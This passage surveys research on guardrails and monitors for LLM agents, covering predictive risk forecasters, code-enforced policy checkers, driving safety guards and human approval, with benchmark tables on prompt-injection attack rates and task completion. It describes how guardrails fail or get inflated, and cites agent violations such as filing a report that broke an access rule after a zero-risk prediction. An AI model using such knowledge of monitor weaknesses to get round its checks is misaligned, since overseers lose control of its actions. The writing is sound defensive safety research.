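*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter guardrail, Vanguard, to make better forecasts. Vanguard first reads the trajectory so far and writes a short summary of what the agent will probably do next. It then rereads the trajectory along with this summary and labels the situation safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. It blocks the agent only when the label is "unsafe".

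The reward for a summary is

reward = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × usefulness

Similarity measures how closely the summary matches what happened next in the recorded trajectory. Usefulness is the average score of the safety labels the model produces after reading the summary. With λ at 0.5, the two count equally. A summary that describes the next six clicks accurately but leaves out the one that deletes a file would score poorly on usefulness.

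The training set contains about 75,000 partial trajectories, all simulated by language models and labelled by GPT-5.5. The table shows the task completion rate in AgentDojo, followed by attack success rates in four benchmarks. In some of these benchmarks, the attack success rate also includes harmful mistakes that no attacker caused.

| Guardrail | AgentDojo: completed | AgentDojo | Agent-SafetyBench | AgentLAB | LPS-Bench |
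|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 16.6% | 29.3% | 28.8% | 84.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.8% | 6.8% | 12.7% | 14.0% | 38.1% |
| TS-Guard | 61.9% | 8.0% | 10.2% | 16.3% | 33.2% |
| Vanguard | 68.0% | 5.4% | 6.8% | 8.8% | 7.5% |

The improvement was largest on LPS-Bench, which tests long plans whose risks appear late. A forecast should help most with such plans. But Xiong and colleagues measured the completion of harmless tasks only in AgentDojo, using 97 tasks, so a guardrail that blocked almost everything would also have scored well on the other three benchmarks.

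Setting λ to 0.75 cut Vanguard's average attack success rate on three of the benchmarks from 7.2% to 3.4%, the lowest in the study, but the agent then completed only 46.4% of the harmless tasks.

Vanguard's warnings were less reliable when it was given only the first quarter of each trajectory. The average attack success rate was then 28.0% on the same three benchmarks and 49.8% on LPS-Bench.

### Three ways to use a prediction

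All these studies compare an agent that has a complete guardrail with an agent that doesn't, so they can't easily separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of everything else. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, a different group from the one that built the feasibility estimator, tried to do this. They ran the same agents under three conditions:

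- **No Prediction:** the agent chooses its actions without a world model.
- **Prediction-Informed:** the agent can ask a world model about an action, but it decides whether to ask and whether to act on the answer.
- **Prediction-Constrained:** a guardrail checks the proposed actions and blocks those with a high predicted risk. The agent has to revise a blocked action, and the guardrail checks the new version too.

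The world model made SafePred-style predictions, and in the main tests it was the same language model as the agent. The first set of tasks, HarnessAudit, is digital office work with rules about which files and tools each agent may use. Its safety score starts at 100 and drops for violations. The completion score gives partial credit.

| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: informed | Safety: constrained | Completion: none | Completion: informed | Completion: constrained |
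|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Enforced checking made all four agents safer on these tasks. Three of them also completed less, with GLM and Terra completing considerably less. Average token use rose 6.3-fold, from about 135,000 to 850,000 per task.

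Predictions that agents could choose to request did little for safety. The agents requested one in 25% to 47% of tasks and usually changed their action afterward, but an unsafe action became safe in 0% to 20% of recorded cases. Some agents treated a prediction of zero risk as permission to go ahead. In one case, an agent wrote a compliance report, received a zero-risk prediction and filed the report unchanged. The evaluator then recorded a violation of an access rule.

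The household results, from the IS-Bench benchmark, are less favourable to prediction. "Safe success" means that the agent finished the task and the benchmark could confirm it did so safely.

| Agent | Finished: none | Finished: constrained | Safe success: none | Safe success: informed | Safe success: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.6% | 77.6% | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 96.2% | 92.6% | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
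| GLM-5.3-Flash | 98.7% | 94.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.5% | 94.0% | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

The agents finished most of the tasks but rarely in a way that counted as safe. Enforced checking helped Gemini a lot, hurt GLM and made little difference to the other two. It also tripled token use.

Small differences in this table may not reflect any effect of the predictions. Terra's safe success rate in the household tasks was 5.5 percentage points lower when predictions were available, even though it never used the prediction tool. That drop must have come from chance or from the mention of the tool. Gemini's gain of 12.6 points is more likely to reflect a real effect.

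In one household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and instructed the agent to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator reported that the strip could not be switched off. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, even though its output stated that the strip was still live. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

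### Risks further ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately. They gave seven models part of a recorded trajectory and asked whether a particular later action would be risky. That action was up to six actions ahead in the office tasks and up to three in the household tasks.

The models could be fairly accurate overall while missing many of the risks. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that calls every action safe is right 95% of the time but detects none of the risky ones. Recall fell sharply for several models after the first action. The decline was uneven, and some models recovered at later steps.

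Part of this decline may come from the difficulty of predicting what the agent will do, which a model has to do before it can judge whether the fourth action from now will be risky. A forecast that describes a real risk can still count as wrong because the agent did something else. A guardrail may only need to predict that an action makes a later accident likely, without predicting the step at which it will happen. But these results are a reason to doubt a guardrail that blocks an action because it predicts a specific event three steps later.

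### Inverted predictions and a sandbox

In their most revealing experiment, Zhao and colleagues changed the feedback in the constrained condition. In one version, they inverted the predictions, which reversed the guardrail's decisions about which actions to block. In another, they replaced prediction with a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment where the proposed action could run without real consequences, and the guardrail checked the actual result against the safety rules. Each cell in the table gives the safety score followed by the completion score on the office tasks.

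| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Ordinary predictions | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Inverted predictions | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox results | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

A guardrail with its predictions reversed got the best safety score for every agent. This is probably because most proposed actions are harmless, so the reversed guardrail blocks most of what the agent tries, including harmless steps that must come before a harmful one, such as opening customer records before leaking them.

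Zhao and colleagues also replaced the explanation in the feedback with irrelevant text. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They take this as evidence that agents don't use the content of the predictions faithfully. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the guardrail still used the original risk judgment to decide what to block. The result suggests that blocking works without a relevant explanation, but that the explanation helps the agent find another way to finish the task. The same change lowered both of Gemini's scores.

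The sandbox results are also mixed. Qwen and GLM did no better on safety with real results than with predictions, perhaps because the sandbox showed only the effect of the next action. But Gemini's safety score rose by 10 points and its completion score rose slightly, so inaccurate predictions seem to have been a large part of its problem.

### When the agent does less

In any test of a filter, the safety score can rise because the agent does less. The inverted guardrail is an extreme case of this. Suppose the tea-making robot gets 100 requests, serves 90 cups of tea and spills 10. Its owner adds a filter that blocks 80% of requests at random, without predicting which would end in a spill. The robot now serves 18 cups and spills 2. The spill rate per request falls from 10% to 2%, but the robot still spills one cup for every nine it serves.

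The driving monitor that stopped the simulation benefited from the same effect, and so did Vanguard when λ was 0.75. Reporting safety and completion side by side reveals the problem. A joint measure, such as the share of tasks that an agent finishes safely, is harder to inflate, and an inverted guardrail would score close to zero on it. Comparing a trained filter with one that blocks the same share of actions at random would also show whether the trained filter's judgments add any safety.

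A joint measure of safety and task completion makes sense only for legitimate tasks, because an agent asked to help with fraud should complete none of the task. Prompt-injection tests can measure both, because the agent should ignore the attacker and still do what the user asked.

### What the authors of predictive systems could answer

The diagnosis tested a simpler design, not SafePred itself. Its agents mostly checked their own work, whereas SafePred's best results came from large models supervising GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this difference by giving the Qwen agent two other models as predictors. With Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, enforced checking raised the agent's safety score by 2.7 and 3.7 points and lowered its completion score by 1.1 and 2.5 points, respectively. The trade-off remained, but many companies would accept it. SafePred also raised task completion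 on both of its benchmarks, so agents doing less can't explain its results.

Xiong and colleagues have evidence that the content of a forecast matters. When Vanguard judged without its forecast summary, the average attack success rate on three benchmarks rose from 7.2% to 12.3%, and the completion of harmless tasks fell from 68.0% to 55.7%. Removing the summary would make the model worse in any case, because the input is then unlike those it trained on, but a version trained from the start without forecasts did even worse, at 14.9% and 52.6%. Giving Vanguard a summary of what actually happened next lowered the attack success rate to 5.2% without reducing task completion. Nobody has reported testing Vanguard with an inverted forecast, which would be a good further test.

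Pandya and colleagues could reply that their driving test counts only cars that reach the goal, so a guardrail can't succeed by doing nothing. ReGuard also learned from what happened in the simulator, while the diagnosis covers predictions that a language model makes from general knowledge. This reply is strong for driving but weak for office work, where comparable simulators are rare.

The amount of computation is harder to justify. *DreamGuard* (2026) also criticizes language-model look-ahead for needing a lot of computation per action, and proposes a guardrail with its own world model that needs less. Developers could reduce the computation by checking only actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions. But the guardrail would first have to recognize those actions, and the upgrade in Chen and colleagues' Python example looks ordinary even though it can't easily be undone.

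## Checking proposals with rules, tests and people

A guardrail that predicts consequences still relies on a trained model's judgment. Other checks compare a proposal with written rules, with what the agent knows about its surroundings, or with a person's answer. A written rule can't become overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, but the facts it is applied to often come from a trained model and can be wrong.

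### Checking preconditions

In classical planning, every action has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and effects, which are true afterward. For example, before the tea-making robot switches on its kettle, the kettle might need to be on its base and contain water. The effect is that the water is hot.

A precondition checker starts with a list of facts about the kitchen and goes through the plan one action at a time. If the list contains all of an action's preconditions, the checker updates the list with the action's effects and moves on. Otherwise it rejects the plan and reports the missing preconditions. It rejects a plan to switch on the kettle before filling it. It also rejects a plan to fetch a teapot when the kitchen has none, unless the list wrongly includes one.

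*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models should propose plans and external software should verify them. In this design, a plan goes ahead only if it passes every "hard" critic, such as VAL, a program that checks preconditions. If a critic finds a fault, a description of the fault goes into the model's next prompt.

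GPT-4 alone solved about a third of the problems in Blocks World, a standard test about stacking blocks. With feedback from the plan checker VAL, it solved 82% within 15 rounds. Even with feedback, it solved only about 10% in a version with misleading names for the actions and objects, because it rarely proposed a workable plan and a checker can only reject bad ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. In a graph-colouring puzzle, letting it criticize its own answers made the results worse, because it rejected correct ones.

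Part of their argument is now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave newly generated planning problems to several models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360, more than the best specialized planner (234), while the old GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the names. Language models can plan, but there is still reason to check their plans. The researchers used VAL to find out which of Gemini's plans worked, and a robot's plans would need the same check before it acted on them.

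*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) reports that a language-model judge can catch most errors in household plans without formal methods. That may be enough for tidying a room, but a judge can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the plan. A correct precondition checker never passes a plan that breaks its rules, however many plans it checks. Generating more proposals can still produce plans that pass only because a rule is missing or a fact the checker relies on is false.

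Somebody also has to write the preconditions. A language model can draft them, but *Learning Hierarchical Domain Models Through Environment-Grounded Interaction* (2025) notes that the model's errors can lead to invalid plans. The paper's system therefore runs each plan in simulation and compares the results with the expected effects. It has no way to measure new concepts that the language model introduces, so it assumes their definitions are right without checking them.

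### Rules for agents that use software

Many rules for business agents, such as "don't cancel a flight that has already departed", are simple enough for ordinary code to enforce. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the security and safety requirements in three benchmarks and found that code could enforce 74% of them, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks. When the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing the rules in code eliminated a large class of these violations without lowering task completion.

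Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, go further and prove that their checker follows its rules. They write each policy in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. The checker allows a tool call only if all four of these conditions hold:

- at least one rule permits it
- it meets every requirement that applies
- no rule forbids it
- no information needed for the decision is missing or malformed

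Rules can also refer to the past. For example, a rule can require that the agent looked up an order before changing it.

The researchers tested five Qwen models on customer-service tasks. Without the checker, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, and with it they made none. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the checker only refused calls. When it also identified which rule a call broke, success was 70.9%, not significantly different from the rate without a checker.

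In a second test, direct prompt injections succeeded 57.9% of the time without the checker and 5.9% with it. However, the checker gave agents no permission to change anything, so their success rate on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they rarely require changes. On those tasks, the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while the success rate on harmless tasks stayed at about 75%. The checker can't stop harm in the agent's written replies, such as bad medical advice.

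The proof covers the checker but not the policy, so if the policy omits a rule, a checker that works correctly will still allow the harmful calls that rule would have blocked. Sankar and colleagues used a language model to draft their 45 rules and corrected them by hand, and they acknowledge that the proofs would not reveal an omission. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports that Hong and colleagues hand-coded only 23 of the 88 rules in one medical policy. Automatic translation covered more, and software could flag rules that conflict or have no effect, but a rule that passes these checks can still be a mistranslation.

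Some rule-based guards also use a language model while the agent works. *NOMOS* (2026) points out that one of them, VeriGuard, verifies its policy code in advance but has a language model match the agent's data to the policy's terms. If that model labels a steel mug "ceramic", a ban on metal in the microwave won't stop the agent from microwaving the mug and risking a fire, even if the code enforces the ban perfectly.

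### Five rules for a self-driving car

The same dependence on learned inputs appears in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026), which adds a rule-based guard to TFv6, a trained network that drives a simulated car. TFv6 proposes a steering command s and a speed command u, which runs from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle). Four rules limit u to account for obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians. A fifth limits s so that the car doesn't turn too sharply at speed.

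Most of the speed rules work out the fastest speed from which the car can still stop:

v_stop = √(2 × braking rate × distance)

limit on u = (v_stop − current speed) / v_comfort

Here v_comfort is a constant that converts a difference in speed into a command. Suppose the car is 10 metres from a stop line, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and has a v_comfort of 5. Then v_stop is 10 metres per second. If the car is travelling at 12, the limit on u is −0.4. If TFv6 proposes light throttle, the guard changes u to −0.4 and keeps the steering unchanged. In general, the guard picks the allowed command closest to the proposed one.

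The guard adds no trained parts, but most of its information comes from TFv6. The network identifies objects, draws a map of the scene and plans the path that the obstacle rule checks. The red-light rule also depends on a learned confidence score, so the car brakes less firmly for a light that TFv6 is unsure about. Radar, the main exception, can detect a solid object that the network doesn't recognize, and in one test it stopped the car from driving into a wall painted to look like open road.

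The researchers tested the guard on 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair had the same hazard, but one used familiar objects and layouts and the other used unfamiliar ones.

| Measure | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, guard | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The guard raised success on unfamiliar routes by 10.6 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 15%. On familiar routes, it lowered success by 1.0 percentage point and the driving score by 3.5 points. The figures without the guard come from a public leaderboard, so variation between runs may explain the smaller differences.

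Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, but the guard also made the car slower. Penalties for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and more routes ran out of time. In one case, TFv6 planned a path into the oncoming lane. The guard stopped the car, but the car stayed there because the guard can't plan a better path.

### When perception gets the facts wrong

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) measured how much damage perception errors can do. In one set-up, a vision-language model answered yes-or-no questions about an image, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and classical planning software used the answers to make a plan and check each action. In the other, the model chose the actions itself.

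Agents solved 46% of Blocks World tasks with the planning software and 9% when the vision-language model chose the actions. But in a simulated household, they solved 5% with the planning software and 34% with the model alone. Even the strongest models were right less than 90% of the time about whether some things were open, within reach or next to each other. A household task could require up to 120 such answers. If each answer were right 99% of the time and errors were independent, all 120 would be right in only 30% of tasks.

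If the model wrongly marked a precondition as false, the planner could reach a dead end, and if it wrongly marked one as true, the robot kept attempting an impossible action. Showing the model its earlier mistakes didn't help much.

The model that planned directly may not have perceived the kitchen any better. When the researchers gave one model blank images, its household success rate stayed at 24%, so it seems to have relied on the text it received and on general knowledge of homes.

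### Checking goals against what the agent knows

A robot can also use its own knowledge to check whether a suggested goal makes sense. Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, did this with a system called STARS. For each object, such as a mug in the dish rack, GPT-3 suggested several goals. The robot then simulated using each suggestion and checked three things:

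- whether it could understand every word
- whether it could see every object mentioned
- whether it could do what the goal required, such as picking up the object

If a suggestion failed, the robot sent GPT-3 the reason, such as "No. Cannot see a cabinet", and checked the new suggestions the same way. GPT-4 then chose the most reasonable of the remaining goals.

The table compares STARS with ordinary prompting in a simulated kitchen and office. The last two columns show how many words a person had to provide for the robot to complete the whole task correctly.

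| Task | Completed, prompting | Completed, STARS | Words, prompting | Words, STARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the kitchen | 52.5% | 77.5% | 403 | 127 |
| Store groceries | 66.7% | 94.4% | 92 | 44 |
| Organize the office | 35.7% | 92.9% | 184 | 60 |

With human feedback, STARS and ordinary prompting both completed every task, but STARS mostly needed a yes or no from the person, while ordinary prompting often needed a description of the goal. The checks were important because 58% to 85% of GPT-3's suggestions were unusable, depending on the task. Generating more suggestions without checking them didn't help.

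In the kitchen, every goal that STARS used was at least reasonable, but more than a fifth were not what the user wanted. A feasibility check would have missed this problem. The robot couldn't tell clean mugs from dirty ones. When the researchers told GPT-4 to assume that dishes on the table were dirty, completion rose to 92.5%.

GPT-3 is old, and current models would probably make fewer unusable suggestions. Sankar and colleagues' later software repairs proposals more strictly. When a tool call breaks a rule because of a wrong value, the software can search for a small change and prove that the policy allows the new call. It found such a change for 88 of 252 of these calls, typically in 2 milliseconds. The researchers ran the search only on recorded calls, so they don't know whether it would have helped the agents. The policy may also allow a change the customer doesn't want, such as charging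 a card instead of using a travel certificate.

### Asking when several plans are plausible

Some questions only the user can answer. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo that decides when a robot should ask:

1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability of being right.
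3. The robot keeps every option above a cutoff.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.2 and the owner asks for hot water. If the model gives 0.5 to the kettle and 0.3 to the steel mug in the microwave, the robot asks which one to use. If it gives 0.9 to the kettle, the robot goes ahead.

The researchers set this cutoff with conformal prediction, which UNISafe also uses to set its alarm threshold. They labelled the right option in 400 example scenarios, then chose a cutoff that the right option should pass in at least 85% of new scenarios of the same kind. If the person always picks the right option when it is offered, the robot will choose correctly at least 85% of the time. For tasks with several steps, the calibration uses the lowest probability that the right option receives at any step.

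The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. GPT-3.5 was strongly biased towards options D and E regardless of their content, but still met the 85% target. The robot had to ask for help more often, in 86% of cases compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

On a real kitchen robot with an 85% target, KnowNo led to the right plan in 87% of trials, up from 62% without help. But the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan, not the robot's ability to carry it out. In a food-sorting task with a 75% target, the robot succeeded in 74% of trials, up from 38% without help, and asked at least one question in 92% of trials.

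The guarantee also assumes the text description of the scene is correct. If the description wrongly includes a teapot, the model may give "fetch the teapot" a probability of 0.95, and the robot won't ask. Calibration accounts for such errors only if they are about as common in the example scenarios as in the robot's kitchen.

### Working out which goal the user means

An agent can misunderstand an ambiguous request and carry out the wrong goal without making an error along the way. "Take care of this email" might mean reply to it, archive it or delete it. In *GIST-CMTF* (Suresh Babu and Shukla, 2026), a language model lists possible goals with a confidence for each. If the highest confidence is too low or too close to the second highest, the agent asks the user to clarify. It can also ask when information is missing or the action is risky. Once the goal is clear, software uses each tool's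 preconditions and effects to work out which tool is needed next, and shows the agent only that tool.

They tested seven models on 120 tasks. The table compares their method with one that always picks the most likely goal.

| Measure | Most likely goal | GIST-CMTF |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 80.1% | 97.0% |
| Wrong goal carried out | 19.4% | 2.5% |
| Wrong goal, ambiguous requests only | 46.8% | 2.1% |

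The drawback is that the agent asked unnecessary questions in 16.8% of runs with clear requests. On those requests, simply choosing the goal whose description best matched the user's words succeeded 98.9% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the agent.

The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.8, gained little, completing 97.5% of the tasks with every tool visible and no goal check, and 100% with GIST-CMTF. The tasks were synthetic, the right goal was always on a fixed list, and one answer from the user was always enough to identify it. GIST-CMTF would help a robot whose owner wants tea for four guests only if "make four cups" was among the goals the robot considered.

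### The limits of human approval

A person who approves an agent's actions is also a filter and can make the same two kinds of error. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and 1 request in 100 is bad. If the person catches 95% of the bad ones, one gets through about every 40 days. If they get tired of reading and catch only half, one gets through about every 4 days. Most requests are fine, so approving without reading will usually seem to work.

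KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people always answer correctly, so it doesn't cover this problem. The experiments by Sankar and colleagues and by Suresh Babu and Shukla used simulated users, who don't get tired, so the results don't show how well people would answer after a month of questions. A robot that asks in 92% of trials would give people many chances to answer carelessly.

Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the cycle of proposing and checking plans, partly because it would take too much of people's time. They also worry about the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues. Similarly, someone who keeps prompting a model until its plan looks right may be doing much of the planning. In this design, experts help write the rules once for each type of task, and users clarify what they want once for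 each problem.

*VeriPlan* (2025) takes a similar approach. Users set constraints, and software checks each plan against them. Participants said this reduced their worry about undetected errors, but users can still forget to set a constraint.

Suresh Babu and Shukla recommend that agents ask for approval more readily before sending, deleting or sharing something than before reading it. An approval should also be specific. In Sankar and colleagues' system, an approval covers one exact action and works only once, so a customer who agrees to a $20 refund hasn't approved a $200 one. The system still needs an accurate record of what the customer agreed to, and in the experiments, the language model that produced this record sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.
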